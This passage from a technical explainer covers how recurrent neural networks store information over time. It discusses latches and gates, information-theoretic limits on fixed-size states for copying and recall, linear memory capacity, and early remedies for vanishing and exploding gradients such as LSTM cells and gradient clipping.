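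This solution works only because there is a single flag. If a later flag can replace the stored bit, no plain unit can do the task. Call the state s₊ when it stores 1 and s₋ when it stores −1, and suppose that a higher state means 1. At a step without a flag, s₊ followed by an input of −1 must still end up above s₋ followed by an input of 1. The flag and constant terms are the same in both cases, so this requires

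U(s₊ − s₋) > 2W₁

At a step with a flag, the order must reverse because the new input determines the answer. This requires U(s₊ − s₋) < 2W₁, which contradicts the first condition. The argument holds for any weights, any constant term and any increasing function in place of tanh.

### A second unit or a gate

Two plain units can do the task with repeated flags:

- Loading unit: u_t = tanh(5(F_t + x_t − 1))
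- Holding unit: v_t = tanh(5(u_{t−1} + v_{t−1} − 2F_t − 1))

Both start at −1, and the answer is the sign of u + v + 1. The loading unit rises to 1 only when a flag arrives with an information bit of 1. A flag also resets the holding unit to −1, and at the next step without a flag the holding unit takes over the new bit. Rounded to whole numbers, the states in a short example are:

| Step | Information bit | Flag | Loading unit | Holding unit | Answer |
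|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | none yet |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

So a second dimension can be necessary to select a single bit, but not to hold it for longer. The same two units work for a sequence of any length.

The construction in Zhu and colleagues similarly uses one unit to load the bit and another to hold it, but while the holding unit stores the bit, it copies its previous value exactly, so its derivative is 1 and the gradient does not fade. The unit can hold any value in a range unchanged, so nothing would correct a disturbance. The memory is safe only because the loading unit blocks every unflagged input. Exact copying depends on the piecewise-linear function having a straight section, which tanh does not have. In the tanh version above, the holding unit's derivative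 is about 0.0009 per step, so the gradient vanishes almost at once.

A gate solves the selection problem with one dimension. Zhu and colleagues prove this for the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the prototypical recurrent unit, a simpler design with a single gate. They count only the LSTM's cell value as its state, although it also passes on an output, but the other two really do carry one number. Apart from a constant scale, their GRU follows

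s_t = (1 − z_t) s_{t−1} + z_t x_t

where z_t is the gate, computed as the logistic function of aF_t, and a is a weight. At a = 4, the unit keeps 98% of its old state and takes in 2% of the input at an ordinary step, and these proportions swap at the flag. In the 20-step simulations, this setting kept the two classes fully separate. At a = 0.5 the unit kept only 62% per ordinary step, and the classes merged.

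Longer sequences need a larger a, but the state is still one number. Let A be the fraction of the state that the unit keeps at an ordinary step, and n the number of steps. Even if every other input opposes the flagged bit, the answer is correct whenever A^n is above one half. This requires an a of about 7.3 for 1,000 steps and about 14.2 for a million. Each holding step also multiplies the gradient by A, so the gradient shrinks by less than half over the whole sequence. The gate weakens noise before it reaches the state, whereas in the 1994 latch the noise arrived at full strength and the latch had to keep pulling the state back to its resting value.

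Keeping the derivative close to 1 creates a different training problem. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, found that as a network's memory lengthens, its output becomes more sensitive to changes in its parameters, even when gradients do not explode. For instance, lowering A from 0.999 to 0.998 weakens a 10-step memory by 1% but a 1,000-step memory by 63%.

Zhu and colleagues also trained plain two-unit tanh networks by backpropagation. Successful networks typically used one unit to load the bit and the other to hold it. The second unit made a solution possible, but training succeeded much less often as the sequences got longer. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the vanishing gradient.

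### Trained networks with small states

A GRU with two hidden units did as well as any model tested in a 2022 study by Seif, Loos and colleagues, *The impact of memory on learning sequence-to-sequence tasks*. The input was the noisy position of a particle in a trap that jumped between −1 and 1, and the network had to report the trap's position at each step. The researchers controlled the sequence's memory by changing how regular the waiting times between jumps were. When the waiting times were completely irregular, the sequence had no memory. Making them more regular made the earlier history useful, because the time since the last jump helped to predict the next.

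Seif and colleagues compared GRUs with models that read a fixed window of recent positions. At every level of memory, two hidden units were enough to match the models with the largest window, and adding more units did not improve performance. They suggest that the error was near the lowest possible for this task. But the correlations in these sequences decay exponentially, so the result does not show that two units can handle very long dependencies.

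The LSTM experiments of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber provide a longer test with a fixed state. Each step presented a random number between −1 and 1 and a marker. At the end, the network had to give the sum of the two marked numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, to within 0.04. The same network of four memory cells learned this at each length:

| Approximate sequence length | Training sequences needed | Errors on 2,560 test sequences |
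|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74,000 | 1 |
| 500 | 209,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 853,000 | 1 |

Making the sequences ten times longer required more than eleven times as many training sequences, but no more memory cells.

In larger models, state size and duration can still be linked. *Stuffed Mamba* tested how far back in a text Mamba-2 language models could find a five-digit passkey, and the maximum text length grew exponentially with state size. Only the text around the passkey got longer across tests. A Mamba-2 state is a weighted sum of what the model has written from every token, so irrelevant tokens interfere with the passkey unless the model writes them weakly or lets them decay. A larger state has more room to keep the passkey separate from those tokens.

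### Slow and fast state variables

In 1995 El Hihi and Bengio proposed handling long-term dependencies by dividing the state into variables that change at different speeds. They assumed that these dependencies rarely rely on exact timing, so slow variables can carry them while fast ones follow recent details.

The slow variables shorten the path that information and gradients take through time. If a unit updates only at every tenth step, an error sent back 100 steps is multiplied by 10 derivatives instead of 100. If each derivative is 0.62, the error shrinks to about 0.008 of its original size instead of 10⁻²¹. It still shrinks exponentially, but takes ten times as many steps to shrink by the same amount. El Hihi and Bengio found that longer time scales let a network learn proportionally longer dependencies.

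The experiments compared networks with one, two, three, four and six time scales, all trained by backpropagation through time. The first test was the two-sequence task, with three informative inputs and sequences of 10, 20, 40 or 100 steps. Each network had 10 trials at each length, with 30 training sequences. Adding time scales clearly reduced the error on long sequences. The networks with more time scales may also have had more units, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of organisation from that of size. But the network with a single time scale was already large enough for the task, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber solved a version with one informative input by guessing the weights of a network with a single hidden unit.

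In the second test, a network with four time scales and random weights generated the sequences that the other networks had to learn. More levels helped again, though data from a layered network naturally favour layered networks.

The idea of slow and fast states is still used. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) describes slower recurrent states in the same terms, as a way to preserve information for longer and shorten the path that gradients travel. It separately lists models that expand the state from a vector to a matrix in order to store more associations.

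## How much can a state of fixed size hold?

A model needs a larger state to remember more information, but not simply to remember it for longer. The minimum size follows from counting the values a state can take. A state of b bits has at most 2^b possible values, so a model can use it to distinguish at most 2^b different pasts. This argument does not involve gradients, and it applies to both trained and untrained models.

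Suppose a model reads T random tokens from a vocabulary of V and must then repeat them exactly. There are V^T possible sequences. If two of them leave the model in the same state, its output from then on is the same for both, so it gets at least one of them wrong. To copy every sequence correctly, the model needs a different final state for each:

2^b ≥ V^T, or b ≥ T log₂ V

For example, a state of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each has 16,384 bits. With a vocabulary of 8,192, each token takes log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits to specify, and 16,384 / 13 ≈ 1,260.3. The model can therefore reliably copy at most 1,260 random tokens, regardless of how many parameters it has, how it updates its state, or how long the delay is before it copies them.

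### Partly correct copies

A model could manage with less state if it were allowed to fail sometimes. Jelassi and colleagues prove a limit on how much less when a copy counts as correct only if every token is right. Each state leads to one output, so a model with b bits of state can reproduce at most 2^b of the V^T possible sequences. Its chance of copying a random sequence perfectly is therefore at most 2^b / V^T. The proof assumes a finite set of states and a model that always outputs its most probable token. It does not restrict the parameters or the computing time per step.

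The share of copies that can be perfect falls sharply past this limit. In the example, 1,261 tokens need 16,393 bits, nine more than the state has, so at most one copy in 512 can be perfect. At 1,262 tokens, at most about one in four million can be.

The same count applies to Transformers, but their key-value cache grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that copies by finding the earlier occurrence of the last n tokens and repeating the token that followed. It can fail only if some run of n tokens occurs twice, which has probability below T²/V^n in a random sequence of T tokens. For 1,260 tokens and n = 3, this is about three in a million. Its memory grows in proportion to T, apart from logarithmic factors, which is close to the slowest growth the count allows.

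Accuracy per token falls much more gently than the share of perfect copies. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the limit. Suppose someone guesses a token and is wrong with probability ε. To correct the guess, they would first need to know whether it was wrong, which takes at most

h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits on average. If it was wrong, they would need up to log₂(V − 1) more bits to pick out the right token from the others. The state must have supplied the rest of the token's log₂ V bits. With T independent tokens, this means

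b ≥ T × [log₂ V − h(ε) − ε log₂(V − 1)]

For the state of 16,384 bits and the vocabulary of 8,192, the limits are:

| Accuracy per token | Bits needed per token | Most tokens allowed | Tokens if the model stores 1,260 and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.0 | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| 99% | 12.8 | 1,281 | 1,272 |
| 90% | 11.2 | 1,458 | 1,400 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 2,978 | 2,520 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 19,712 | about 12,600 |

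The crude strategy in the last column comes close to the limit at high accuracy, so tolerating a few errors only slightly reduces the state size needed.

### A question about one item

Copying requires a model to reproduce its whole input, while many uses of memory need only one item. In associative recall, a model reads pairs of keys and values and must then return the value for a given key. If the key comes after the pairs, a state much smaller than the one needed for copying is not enough, even though the answer is a single token.

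*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) proves this using the index problem. Alice has a string of N bits, and Bob has a position i. Alice may send Bob one message, and he must then name the bit at position i. An earlier theorem shows that her message has to grow in proportion to N, even if Bob needs to be right only two-thirds of the time.

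Alice and Bob could do this with a recurrent model that solves associative recall. Alice runs the model on her string, written as the pairs (1, x₁), (2, x₂) and so on, and sends Bob the final state. Bob enters i as the query, and the model outputs xᵢ. If the state were much smaller than N bits, Alice's message would be shorter than the theorem permits. Any recurrent model that solves associative recall with N pairs therefore needs a state that grows at least in proportion to N. The same holds for multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which includes the single-query task as a special case.

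Compared with the copying theorem, this result covers a single question and allows for errors. It assumes that each number in the state has a bounded number of bits and that the values to be recalled are single bits, and it gives a growth rate without a constant. For larger alphabets, *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites an exact version, in which the message needs at least N log₂ k bits if Bob must always be right and each entry is one of k symbols. This is as many as copying needs, because Bob could try every position in turn on the same saved state and so recover the whole string.

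Each channel in Mamba, a recurrent language model design, has its own state vector, so the number of entries in the state is the model's width times its state dimension. The bound requires this product to grow with N. Arora and colleagues' corollary for Mamba mistakenly uses the sum of the two, although their formula for measuring state size in experiments uses the product.

How much the model must remember depends on whether the question comes before or after the data. If the key comes first, the model has to remember only that key and, once it appears in the list, its value. With a vocabulary of 8,192, this takes about 26 bits, however long the list is.

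*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) states the limit as an average. With B bits of state and N independent items, a state fixed before the question arrives holds on average at most B/N bits about the item asked about. When the items need twice the state's capacity, as with 2,520 values of 13 bits each in 16,384 bits, this bound is 6.5 bits. The model may store half the items in full or half the information about each, but by Fano's inequality it gets at least 42% of the answers wrong.

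A long input can contain few separate facts. In the task of *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026), keys can recur, and the right answer is whatever followed the key's latest occurrence. A purely recurrent model that succeeds with 90% probability needs a state that grows at least as fast as W log W bits, where W is the number of symbols. This bound applies to the total state across all layers, so extra layers help only by adding bits. In the hard cases, half the symbols serve as keys and half as values. A table with the latest value for every key takes (W/2) log₂(W/2) bits, or 49,152 bits for W = 8,192. This table is enough for an input of any length because new values replace old ones.

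### The "impossibility triangle"

A more general theorem comes from Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*. It concerns three properties that a designer might want: a cost per step that does not grow with the input, a state that does not grow with the input, and recall of a number of facts proportional to the input's length. According to the theorem, no model has all three. It also puts a number on the limit. A model with q bits of state that answers with error probability ε can recall at most

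n ≤ q / [(1 − ε) log₂ V − 1]

key-value pairs. The proof has three steps:

1. The state has q bits, so it can contain at most q bits of information about all the values together.
2. By Fano's inequality, an answer with error probability ε must contain at least (1 − ε) log₂ V − 1 bits about the correct value. The model computes the answer from the state and the key, and computation cannot add information about the value, so the state must already contain that much.
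3. The values are independent, so the requirements for the n values add up. Their total cannot exceed q.

For 16,384 bits, a vocabulary of 8,192 and 90% accuracy, this allows 1,531 pairs. The table above gives 1,458 because it uses the exact form of Fano's inequality, which Zhou simplifies by rounding h(ε) up to 1.

The simplified formula is too weak at low accuracy. With 32 symbols, 10% accuracy is about three times chance, but (1 − ε) log₂ V − 1 is −0.5, so the formula sets no limit. Zhou's proof wrongly treats this quantity as positive for every accuracy above chance. The exact inequality repairs the proof because it requires the state to hold some information whenever a model does better than chance.

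The theorem's name is also misleading, because the proof never uses the limit on computation. Zhou says any two of the three properties are compatible, and offers a model that has a small state and good recall but needs a lot of computation. However, that model rereads the whole input from outside storage when the question arrives, while the theorem's definition of a model requires it to answer from its state. Under that definition, a fixed state is incompatible with recall that grows with the input, even with unlimited computing time.

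The triangle theorem adds to the index argument an explicit limit that accounts for the vocabulary and the error rate, but it doesn't establish whether an actual recurrence could come near that limit. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds in both directions. Its lower bound is similar to Zhou's, but the proof treats the error rate on one query as the error rate for recovering the entire list. With a single-query error rate, the amount to subtract is up to one bit per pair, as in Zhou's formula, rather than one bit in total. This correction doesn't affect the paper's growth rate, which is the number of facts times log V.

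From the other side, they construct a simplified linear Mamba that achieves the same growth rate. It gives every token a vector nearly at right angles to the others. As in linear attention, each pair adds the product of its value and key vectors to a matrix state. Multiplying the state by a query vector then returns the matching value, plus interference from all the other pairs. For F pairs, with embedding dimension D and state dimension N, the accuracy is approximately

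Φ(√(ND/F) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that F is much larger than N and D.

It gives 50% accuracy at ND = 2F ln V. With a vocabulary of 8,192, ND is about 18 per pair, and since this model's state has 2ND entries, each pair takes up about 36 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the model uses about 580 bits to store a 12-bit value (half the vocabulary is reserved for keys). The construction's state size therefore grows at the same rate as the lower bound, but with a much larger constant.

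### Storing everything in one number

All these theorems assume that the state has finitely many bits. In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that without this restriction a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that a neuron with arbitrary precision can store the machine's whole tape in the digits of its value, however long the tape becomes.

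A single number is enough to show the idea. Let each input x_t be 0 or 1, and let

a_t = (a_{t−1} + x_t) / 2

Suppose the state is a single number, and each step adds the new input, 0 or 1, and halves the result. Starting from zero, the inputs 1, 0 and 1 give states of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. In binary, 0.625 is 0.101, whose digits after the point are the inputs, latest first. Doubling the state gives the latest input as the whole part, and removing that part and repeating recovers the earlier ones. With exact real numbers, this one-dimensional state keeps every input.

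With 16 binary digits, the seventeenth input pushes out the first. The tenth digit is worth about 0.001, so random noise of that size also hides everything before the latest ten or so inputs. The halving state stores many bits, while the one-neuron latch of 1994 stores only one, but the latch corrects disturbances to its bit and the halving state does not. The halving state's derivative is one half, so its gradient vanishes as well.

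Formal results support this. According to *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019), the Turing machine construction needs infinite precision and an unlimited number of computing steps. With bounded precision and one step per input, simple tanh networks can do no more than finite-state machines. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) draws the same contrast for networks of on-off units. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) cites earlier work showing that noise reduces an analogue network's power to that of a finite-state machine or below. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* adds that gradient descent is unlikely to find constructions that depend on arbitrary precision.

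Zhou tries to exclude infinite precision in another way, by requiring that one update magnify the difference between two states by at most some factor L. This condition is not enough, because the halving rule satisfies it with L = ½ and still keeps the entire past if the arithmetic is exact. For L above 1, the ceiling that Zhou derives rises with the length of the input, so it is not a fixed limit either. Finite precision itself, or noise, does prevent a state of fixed size from storing unlimited information.

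### Linear networks

Another line of theory counts remembered numbers instead of bits. Here the inputs are real numbers, and the question is how well a weighted sum of the state's entries can reconstruct the input from τ steps ago. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, define the memory capacity at delay τ as

MC_τ = 1 − (smallest possible mean squared error) / (variance of the input)

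The capacity at a given delay is 1 if the state allows a perfect reconstruction of the input from that many steps earlier, and 0 if the state is no help. The capacities at all delays, including zero, cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions in the state. Herbert Jaeger introduced the measure in 2002 and proved this limit for independent inputs.

A network with one unit shows how the limit works. Let x_t = a x_{t−1} + z_t, where the inputs z_t are independent and a is between 0 and 1. The capacity at delay τ is (1 − a²)a^{2τ}. For a = 0.5, the capacities at delays 0, 1 and 2 are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.05. For a = 0.9, they are 0.19, 0.15 and 0.12. The capacities over all delays add up to exactly 1 in both cases, so a slower decay increases capacity at long delays only by reducing it at short ones.

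The general bound follows from geometry. Independent inputs, scaled to length 1, behave like perpendicular unit vectors, and the readouts of an N-dimensional state span a space of at most N dimensions. The capacity at each delay is the squared length of one input's projection onto that space. These squared lengths add up to at most N, however many inputs there are.

In *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*, Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020) analyze a linear network x_t = A x_{t−1} + C z_t with N units. They prove that if the inputs are independent and their effects eventually die out, the total capacity equals the rank of the controllability matrix, whose columns are C, AC, A²C and so on up to A^{N−1}C. The rank is the number of independent directions in which past inputs can move the state. Ten unconnected units with the same decay rate have a capacity of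 1, because every input moves them in the same direction. Random weights almost always give the full capacity N.

These are limits on linear readout. The halving state is a linear unit with a = 0.5, so its memory capacity is 1. With exact arithmetic, its binary digits contain the entire past, but a weighted sum cannot extract them.

For years, simulations of linear networks gave capacities that differed from the theory and were often well below N. Ballarin and colleagues trace the discrepancy to numerical error. Each column of the controllability matrix is the previous one multiplied by A, so the later columns tend to shrink and point in nearly the same few directions. The columns are independent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them look dependent, which makes the computed rank too low. Estimates from simulated data can err in either direction.

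Some design advice rested on these errors. In 2020, for instance, Claudio Gallicchio argued that sparse connections increase memory. Ballarin and colleagues attribute the apparent increase to the numerical behaviour of different random matrices. They prove that total capacity does not depend on the input weights C, and use this to calculate capacity with a more stable method, whose results agree with the theory.

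Their correction settles what the theorem implies, but it doesn't show what a noisy network could recover. Directions too faint for a computer to distinguish from rounding error would also be hard to recover from a noisy or low-precision state.

### Inputs with structure

The limit of N assumes inputs unrelated to one another. If an input is mostly zeros, a smaller state may be able to hold it. For example, there are about 8.25 trillion ways to place five 1s in a sequence of 1,000 bits, so specifying one of them takes 43 bits instead of 1,000.

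Charles, Yin and Rozell (2016), in *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks*, show that random linear networks can exploit such structure. They build on a 2014 theorem for a single input stream of length T that is sparse, meaning that K non-zero coefficients describe it in some suitable set of patterns. Up to constants, a network with

M ≥ K μ² log⁵ T

units is very likely to keep all such inputs distinguishable, even when T is much larger than M. The factor μ measures how closely the patterns resemble pure waves. Recovering the input takes more than a weighted sum: an optimisation procedure searches for the sparsest input that agrees with the state.

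The factor μ matters because each natural mode of these networks rotates at a random frequency, so the state is in effect a sample of the input's frequency content. A short pulse contains every frequency, so it shows up in any sample. An input made of a few pure waves may fall between the sampled frequencies, and for such inputs the theorem again requires more units than time steps.

Charles and colleagues extend the result to many input streams, which may be sparse or may be mixtures of a few shared patterns, as neighbouring pixels in a video often are. The number of units then has to grow with the amount of independent information and only slowly with the total size of the input. These guarantees are too loose to show how large a network a practical task needs, though they do show how the requirement grows. With K = 1 and every constant in the 2014 theorem set to 1, the bound on the number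 of units, log⁵ T, is below the input length T only for inputs longer than about 330,000 steps.

### Looking further back than the state has dimensions

Total capacity does not settle how well a small state can recall one distant input. François, Orvieto and Bach (2025), in *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, study a linear network with fixed weights that must output, at every step, the input from K steps earlier. Its state has S dimensions, with S smaller than K. For independent inputs, they prove that the mean squared error is at least

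1 − S/K

as a fraction of the input's variance. The task resembles a queue. At any moment, the last K inputs are all still waiting for their turn as output, and the state has room for S.

The memory-capacity bound implies the same lower limit. Capacity cannot increase with delay, because each update can only lose information about an old input. The capacities at delays 1 to K are therefore all at least as large as the capacity at K. Their sum is at most S, so the capacity at K is at most S/K.

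François and colleagues also construct a network that comes within a constant factor of the best possible performance. It combines S decaying oscillations with evenly spaced frequencies, which together pass slow changes in the input and block fast ones. The output is an average of the inputs around K steps back, blurred over about K/S steps. With 250 dimensions and K = 1,000, the blur spans about four steps, and the error is at least 75% of the variance. The uncertainty principle in the paper's title is that a linear network with a fixed state size can reproduce inputs from further back only with more blur.

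Blurring does less damage when neighbouring inputs are similar. If the correlation between inputs k steps apart is ρ^k, the lower bound on the error becomes

1 − 3S / [K(1 − ρ)]

or zero if this is negative. For 50 dimensions and K = 1,000, the floor is 0.70 at ρ = 0.5 and has disappeared at ρ = 0.9. A floor of zero does not guarantee accurate recall, but the theorem no longer rules it out.

The network needs the queue because it must eventually return every input. When a flag marks the one input that matters, as in the Flagged-1-Bit test, a gated network can ignore the rest, and a single number is enough to store that input however long ago it appeared.

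### Below the ceiling

Each of these limits applies to material that the model cannot predict. The copying bound requires 13 bits per token because all 8,192 tokens are equally likely at every step. The state does not have to store tokens that the model can work out from others, but these limits do not show how much that helps with real text.

The bounds are also upper limits, and a model may store far less than they allow. The recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-4B hold a state of about 12.6 million numbers, or 201 million bits at 16 bits each. By the counting argument, that is enough for almost 13 million random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If such a model loses a detail after 10,000 tokens, the counting bound does not explain the loss. The model may overwrite its state too freely, store information inefficiently, or never have learned to keep that detail.

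Comparing a model's recall with its theoretical limit can also mislead. Zhou reports that small trained models used less than 0.1% of that limit. But the test had only 32 symbols and every key had to be different, so no list could contain more than 32 pairs. The formula gives a limit of 18,724 pairs for one of the models, a Mamba with 65,536 bits of state, so even perfect recall of the longest possible list would have used less than 0.2% of it.

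## Did early recurrent networks fail at learning or at storage?

Most of the early failures whose cause researchers isolated were failures of learning. Between 1997 and about 2018, researchers repeatedly made networks remember for longer by changing the wiring, the starting weights or the training rule, often without enlarging the state. They blamed the size of the state mainly in machine translation, where the best-known experiment changed both the storage and the training signal at once.

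### A path on which the error keeps its size

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, attacked the learning problem directly. They built the network's hidden layer from memory cells, each of which holds a number s that changes only by addition:

s_t = s_{t−1} + i_t g_t

y_t = o_t h(s_t)

The network computes new content, the candidate g_t, from the current input and the previous step's outputs. The input gate i_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the candidate enters the cell. The output gate o_t sets how much of the cell's content, rescaled by the function h, reaches the rest of the network.

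The derivative along the direct route from s_{t−1} to s_t is exactly 1, so an error that enters the cell at step 1,000 reaches step 1 undiminished. The cell's old content also affects s_t indirectly, through the previous output, which feeds the gates and the candidate. The 1997 training method cuts off the error on these indirect routes.

In the 1994 latch, the contraction that protects the stored bit also makes the gradient vanish. The direct path in a memory cell does not contract, so it preserves the gradient, but only the input gate protects the cell from unwanted candidates. If these candidates are random with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1,000 of them shift the cell by about 16 with the gate fully open and by about 0.16 with the gate at 0.01. Candidates that mostly share a sign shift it further because they cancel less. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber call this drift, and they counter it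 by starting the input gates nearly closed.

An experiment by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber comes close to a controlled test of whether early recurrent networks failed at learning or at storage. Older networks had failed to repeat a sequence's first symbol at its end when the delay was 10 steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber replaced the single recurrent hidden unit with a single memory cell and an input gate. The new network learned a delay of 100 steps in all 18 trials, after about 5,000 sequences on average, so a shortage of hidden units can't have caused the earlier failures.

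A harder version filled the gap with random distractor symbols. Two memory cells were enough at every delay, and one would have been sufficient. When the delay increased from 50 steps to 1,000 and the number of different distractors increased in proportion, the training needed rose from 30,000 sequences to 49,000. With only 50 different distractors at the longest delay, each appeared more often and training took 203,000 sequences.

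Later LSTMs add a forget gate f_t, which multiplies the old content:

s_t = f_t s_{t−1} + i_t g_t

The derivative along the cell is then f_t, and the gradient can fade again. Practitioners therefore add a constant, or bias, to the gate's input so that the gate starts nearly open. With a bias of 1 and no other input, f_t is 0.73, and 0.2% of the gradient remains after 20 steps. With a bias of 6, f_t is 0.9975, and 8% remains after 1,000 steps.

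### When gradients explode

Gradients can also grow exponentially. Pascanu and colleagues illustrate this with the linear unit x_t = w x_{t−1}. After t steps the state is x_0 w^t, whose derivative with respect to w is t x_0 w^{t−1}. For x_0 = 1 and t = 50, this is 0.29 at w = 0.9 and about 5,300 at w = 1.1. The error surface then has a steep wall next to a flatter region, and an ordinary gradient step taken at the wall moves the weights far away.

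Their remedy is gradient clipping. If the gradient g is longer than a chosen threshold θ, training uses

θ g / ‖g‖

instead, which has the same direction and length θ. The weights then stay near the wall, on ground where ordinary steps work.

Clipping does nothing for a gradient that vanishes. Pascanu and colleagues tested it on a task in which two symbols in a long stream are each A or B, and the network must report at the end which of the four ordered pairs it saw. This takes two bits. On sequences longer than 20 steps, training failed with clipping as it did without. They then added a penalty for every step at which the error signal changes length on its way back. With e for the error signal at a step and J for the Jacobian that carries it one step further back, the penalty is

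(‖eJ‖ / ‖e‖ − 1)²

Training with both methods succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps, and the trained networks handled sequences twice as long as the longest in training.

The penalty is necessary because gradient descent moves toward lower error and may never make the state more sensitive to past inputs on its own. The state needs that sensitivity to carry information from further back, but it also becomes more sensitive to irrelevant inputs, which raises the error at first. The network can learn to ignore those inputs only once an error signal reaches them.

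Exploding gradients are also much easier to spot than vanishing ones. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) explain that the norm of the gradient reveals an explosion at once, whereas a gradient near zero could mean that the data contain no long-term dependency or that the weights are badly set. Gradient clipping is still used. *FlashRNN* (2024), a software library for traditional recurrent networks, offers it at every time step, although its developers find that explosions are rarely a limitation in practice.

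### Orthogonal matrices, slow units and delays

Another approach is to make the recurrent matrix W orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, or unitary, which does the same with complex numbers. In a linear network with such a matrix, the backpropagated error keeps its length over any number of steps. With tanh units it can still shrink, because the slope of tanh is below 1 everywhere except at zero. An orthogonal network also preserves disturbances as well as it preserves information, so, like the memory cell, it lacks the latch's self-correction.

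Mikolov, Joulin and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, made only some of the units slow. Each slow unit keeps 95% of its old value and takes in 5% of new input, with no tanh or similar function in between. About 8% of an input's effect remains after 50 steps, whereas gradients in a plain network were usually close to zero after 5 to 10. They trained the models to predict the next word in Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words, and measured perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better):

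| Network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain, 100 units | 129 |
| Plain, 300 units | 129 |
| 40 fast and 10 slow units | 127 |
| 100 fast and 40 slow units | 115 |
| LSTM, 100 units | 115 |

Tripling the size of the plain network did not improve its results, and a network one-sixth the size of the largest plain one did better. Size did matter on a larger corpus of Wikipedia text, where plain networks of 100, 300 and 500 units reached perplexities of 245, 202 and 184. But adding 40 slow units to the 100-unit network lowered its perplexity to 189, so changing how the state was organised still gave most of the improvement that 400 more plain units gave.

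A network can also have explicit delays, connections that reach back several steps at once. Like El Hihi and Bengio's slow variables, they shorten the path an error travels. But a network with a connection that spans ten steps has to keep its last ten states, so it carries forward ten times as much. If a network with delays succeeds, we therefore can't tell whether the shorter path or the larger memory was responsible. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber considered delay networks practical only for short lags. They also describe Mark Ring's method, which added units whenever a unit received conflicting errors and might need 100 new units to bridge 100 steps.

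### Comparing networks after careful tuning

If one design beats another, it may store more, or it may just be easier to train. Collins and colleagues tried to separate these by training every network as well as they could. They compared six architectures:

- the plain recurrent network
- the IRNN, a plain network that starts with W equal to the identity matrix and replaces tanh with a function that sets negative values to zero
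- the UGRNN, which has a single gate
- the GRU
- the LSTM
- the intersection RNN, which also has gates between layers

They used up to eight layers and matched the networks by parameter count. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, the scale of the initial weights and other settings, using hundreds to thousands of complete training runs for each architecture and task.

To measure what the parameters could store, they gave the networks random inputs with random yes-or-no labels. Such labels have no pattern, so a network can reproduce them only by memorising them in its weights. If it gets a fraction p of b labels right, it has stored

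b [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits. For example, 5,000 labels at 99% accuracy amount to about 4,600 bits. All the architectures stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, with an average of about 5. The plain network stored slightly more than the gated ones.

A different test measured how much the hidden state could store. The network received 64 random numbers and had to return them after 12 steps. Every architecture did this almost perfectly with at least 64 units per layer and made errors with fewer, so a unit held about one real number. The networks had to hold only one input vector for a short time, without also storing a stream of new inputs that would compete with it for space in a fixed-size state.

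Collins and colleagues conclude that memory for inputs was "not a practical bottleneck". Their argument starts from the parameters that gates use. A plain layer of n units has about n² recurrent weights, a GRU layer about 3n² and an LSTM layer about 4n². At equal parameter counts, the plain network has about 1.7 times as many units as the GRU and twice as many as the LSTM. If state size were the limit, the plain network should have predicted Wikipedia text best, but the architectures did about equally well. The comparison with the GRU supports this argument, but the comparison with the LSTM is weaker because each LSTM unit passes on two numbers, so the LSTM's state is about the same size as the plain network's.

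However, none of these tasks required the hidden state to store much information. The Wikipedia test used stretches of 50 characters from a 27-symbol alphabet, which contain at most about 240 bits. In another task, the network had to keep ten counts of open brackets, each from 0 to 9, which takes 33 bits. In the hardest task, it added two positive or negative numbers of up to ten million, which take about 49 bits. The results are good evidence that storage did not limit networks on problems of this size. Today's language models process far longer inputs, and researchers are again debating whether learning or storage is the limit.

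The bracket and addition tasks revealed large differences in how easily the networks trained. With one layer, the plain network could solve both, but its best error on addition was still falling after more than 2,400 training runs. In deeper stacks, only gated networks succeeded. Collins and colleagues also trained 200,000-parameter networks on the bracket task with 1,000 random choices of settings. With one layer, training diverged in 12% of LSTM runs, 16% of GRU runs, 22% of plain runs and 57% of IRNN runs. Few practitioners could do thousands of tuning runs, so in ordinary use the plain network would have looked much less capable than it was.

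### One vector for a whole sentence

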